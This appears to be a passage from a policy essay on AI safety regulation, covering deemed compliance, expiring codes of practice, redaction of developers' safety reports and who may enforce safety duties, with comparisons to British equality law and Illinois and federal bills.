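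Deemed compliance goes further than a code, because a company that meets one set of requirements automatically satisfies another. Under the Illinois text, a developer can choose to follow a federal law instead of the state's if the state agency has found the federal law broadly equivalent or stricter. If the developer breaks the federal rules, it has broken the Illinois act as well. Deemed compliance spares a company from writing two reports about the same incident, and the public loses little as long as the two laws really are equivalent.

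Deemed compliance is riskier when it depends on technical details. Britain's ten-year exemption for ramps and similar features relies on building standards that a parliamentary committee considered badly out of date. Lawson and Orchard call the result "ossification". A provider can be protected from a claim because it followed advice that no expert would give today.

Politics can also stop a code from being updated. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can't issue a statutory code unless ministers agree to put it before Parliament. As of 2021, ministers had been unwilling to do this since the Equality Act's early years, so the commission had to publish guidance without statutory force instead.

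An AI code should therefore expire automatically, perhaps after a year. If nobody renewed it, developers would still owe the general duty, but they could no longer rely on the old code as evidence that they had met it. Companies that liked the code would then have a reason to press for an update. Developers would lose some certainty near the expiry date, but that seems acceptable in a field where a safeguard's cost can fall by more than 90% in a year.

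Legislators could also treat breaking a code as a breach of the duty without treating compliance as proof that a developer had done enough. Britain's 2018 rules on public websites treat a failure to meet the accessibility requirements as a failure to make reasonable adjustments. Each public body also has to publish a statement of where its site falls short and why, and the government checks a sample of sites. This relieves disabled people of some of the work of enforcement. An AI developer could file a similar statement of its model's known weaknesses, although it should send the details to the regulator rather than publish them.

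### Keeping secrets

Some secrecy is unavoidable for AI developers. An employer can explain in open court why it refused someone a stool, but a developer that explained exactly why its filter misses a certain kind of attack would help the next attacker. Both the Illinois text and the federal bill let developers redact reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety.

A company might use these exceptions to hide merely embarrassing information. The federal bill partly addresses this. If an official thinks a redaction in a verification organisation's report covers too much, the Commerce Department has 30 days to review it. In Illinois, the agency receives only the redacted copy, so it would be harder for anyone to tell whether a missing page contained instructions for an attack or an admission of failure. An AI regulator needs to see the full reports, even if the public can't.

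Secrecy also stops a standard from becoming clearer over time. Restaurant managers can learn from *Bowles* because they can read it. If an AI regulator decided fifty disputes in private, the fifty-first developer would know no more about the standard than the first did, as happens in the British county courts. The regulator could publish short anonymous summaries. One might record, for example, that a large hosted service had to adopt a filter that added 1% to its running costs because it blocked most attempts to get help with nerve agents. Other developers would learn a good deal from this about how much they are expected to spend on safety, and the summary would reveal almost nothing about how to get around the filter.

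### Who may bring a case

The state AI laws do not give private parties a right to sue over breaches of their safety duties, so enforcement depends mainly on attorneys general. The federal bill would let the U.S. Attorney General sue for penalties and for orders to comply. State attorneys general who had opted in could do the same, which would help if the federal government stopped enforcing the law. If both sued over the same violation, the state's case would normally have to wait.

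People who suffer harm could still bring negligence claims, but these come too late to prevent the harm. The law could instead let anybody sue a developer over a safeguard it has refused. Because a developer can have hundreds of millions of users, this could produce an enormous number of weak cases, some brought mainly to extract a settlement. Federal courts would also dismiss many of the cases, because these courts require a concrete injury, and a slightly higher risk of a disaster often isn't enough.

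A narrower right would be more manageable. It could let a researcher enforce line 3 of the clause, which requires written reasons for a refusal, but not claim damages. The researcher could then take the refusal to the regulator. Even this narrower right does not exist at present. Both the Illinois text and the federal bill let members of the public report a critical safety incident, but officials must review only developers' reports and "may" review the others.

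The regulator should have to answer a serious report from an outsider within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, and a state court should be able to order it to reply if it doesn't. The court would only have to check whether the regulator had considered the evidence and given a reason, which judges do routinely, so it would not need to understand how the filter works.
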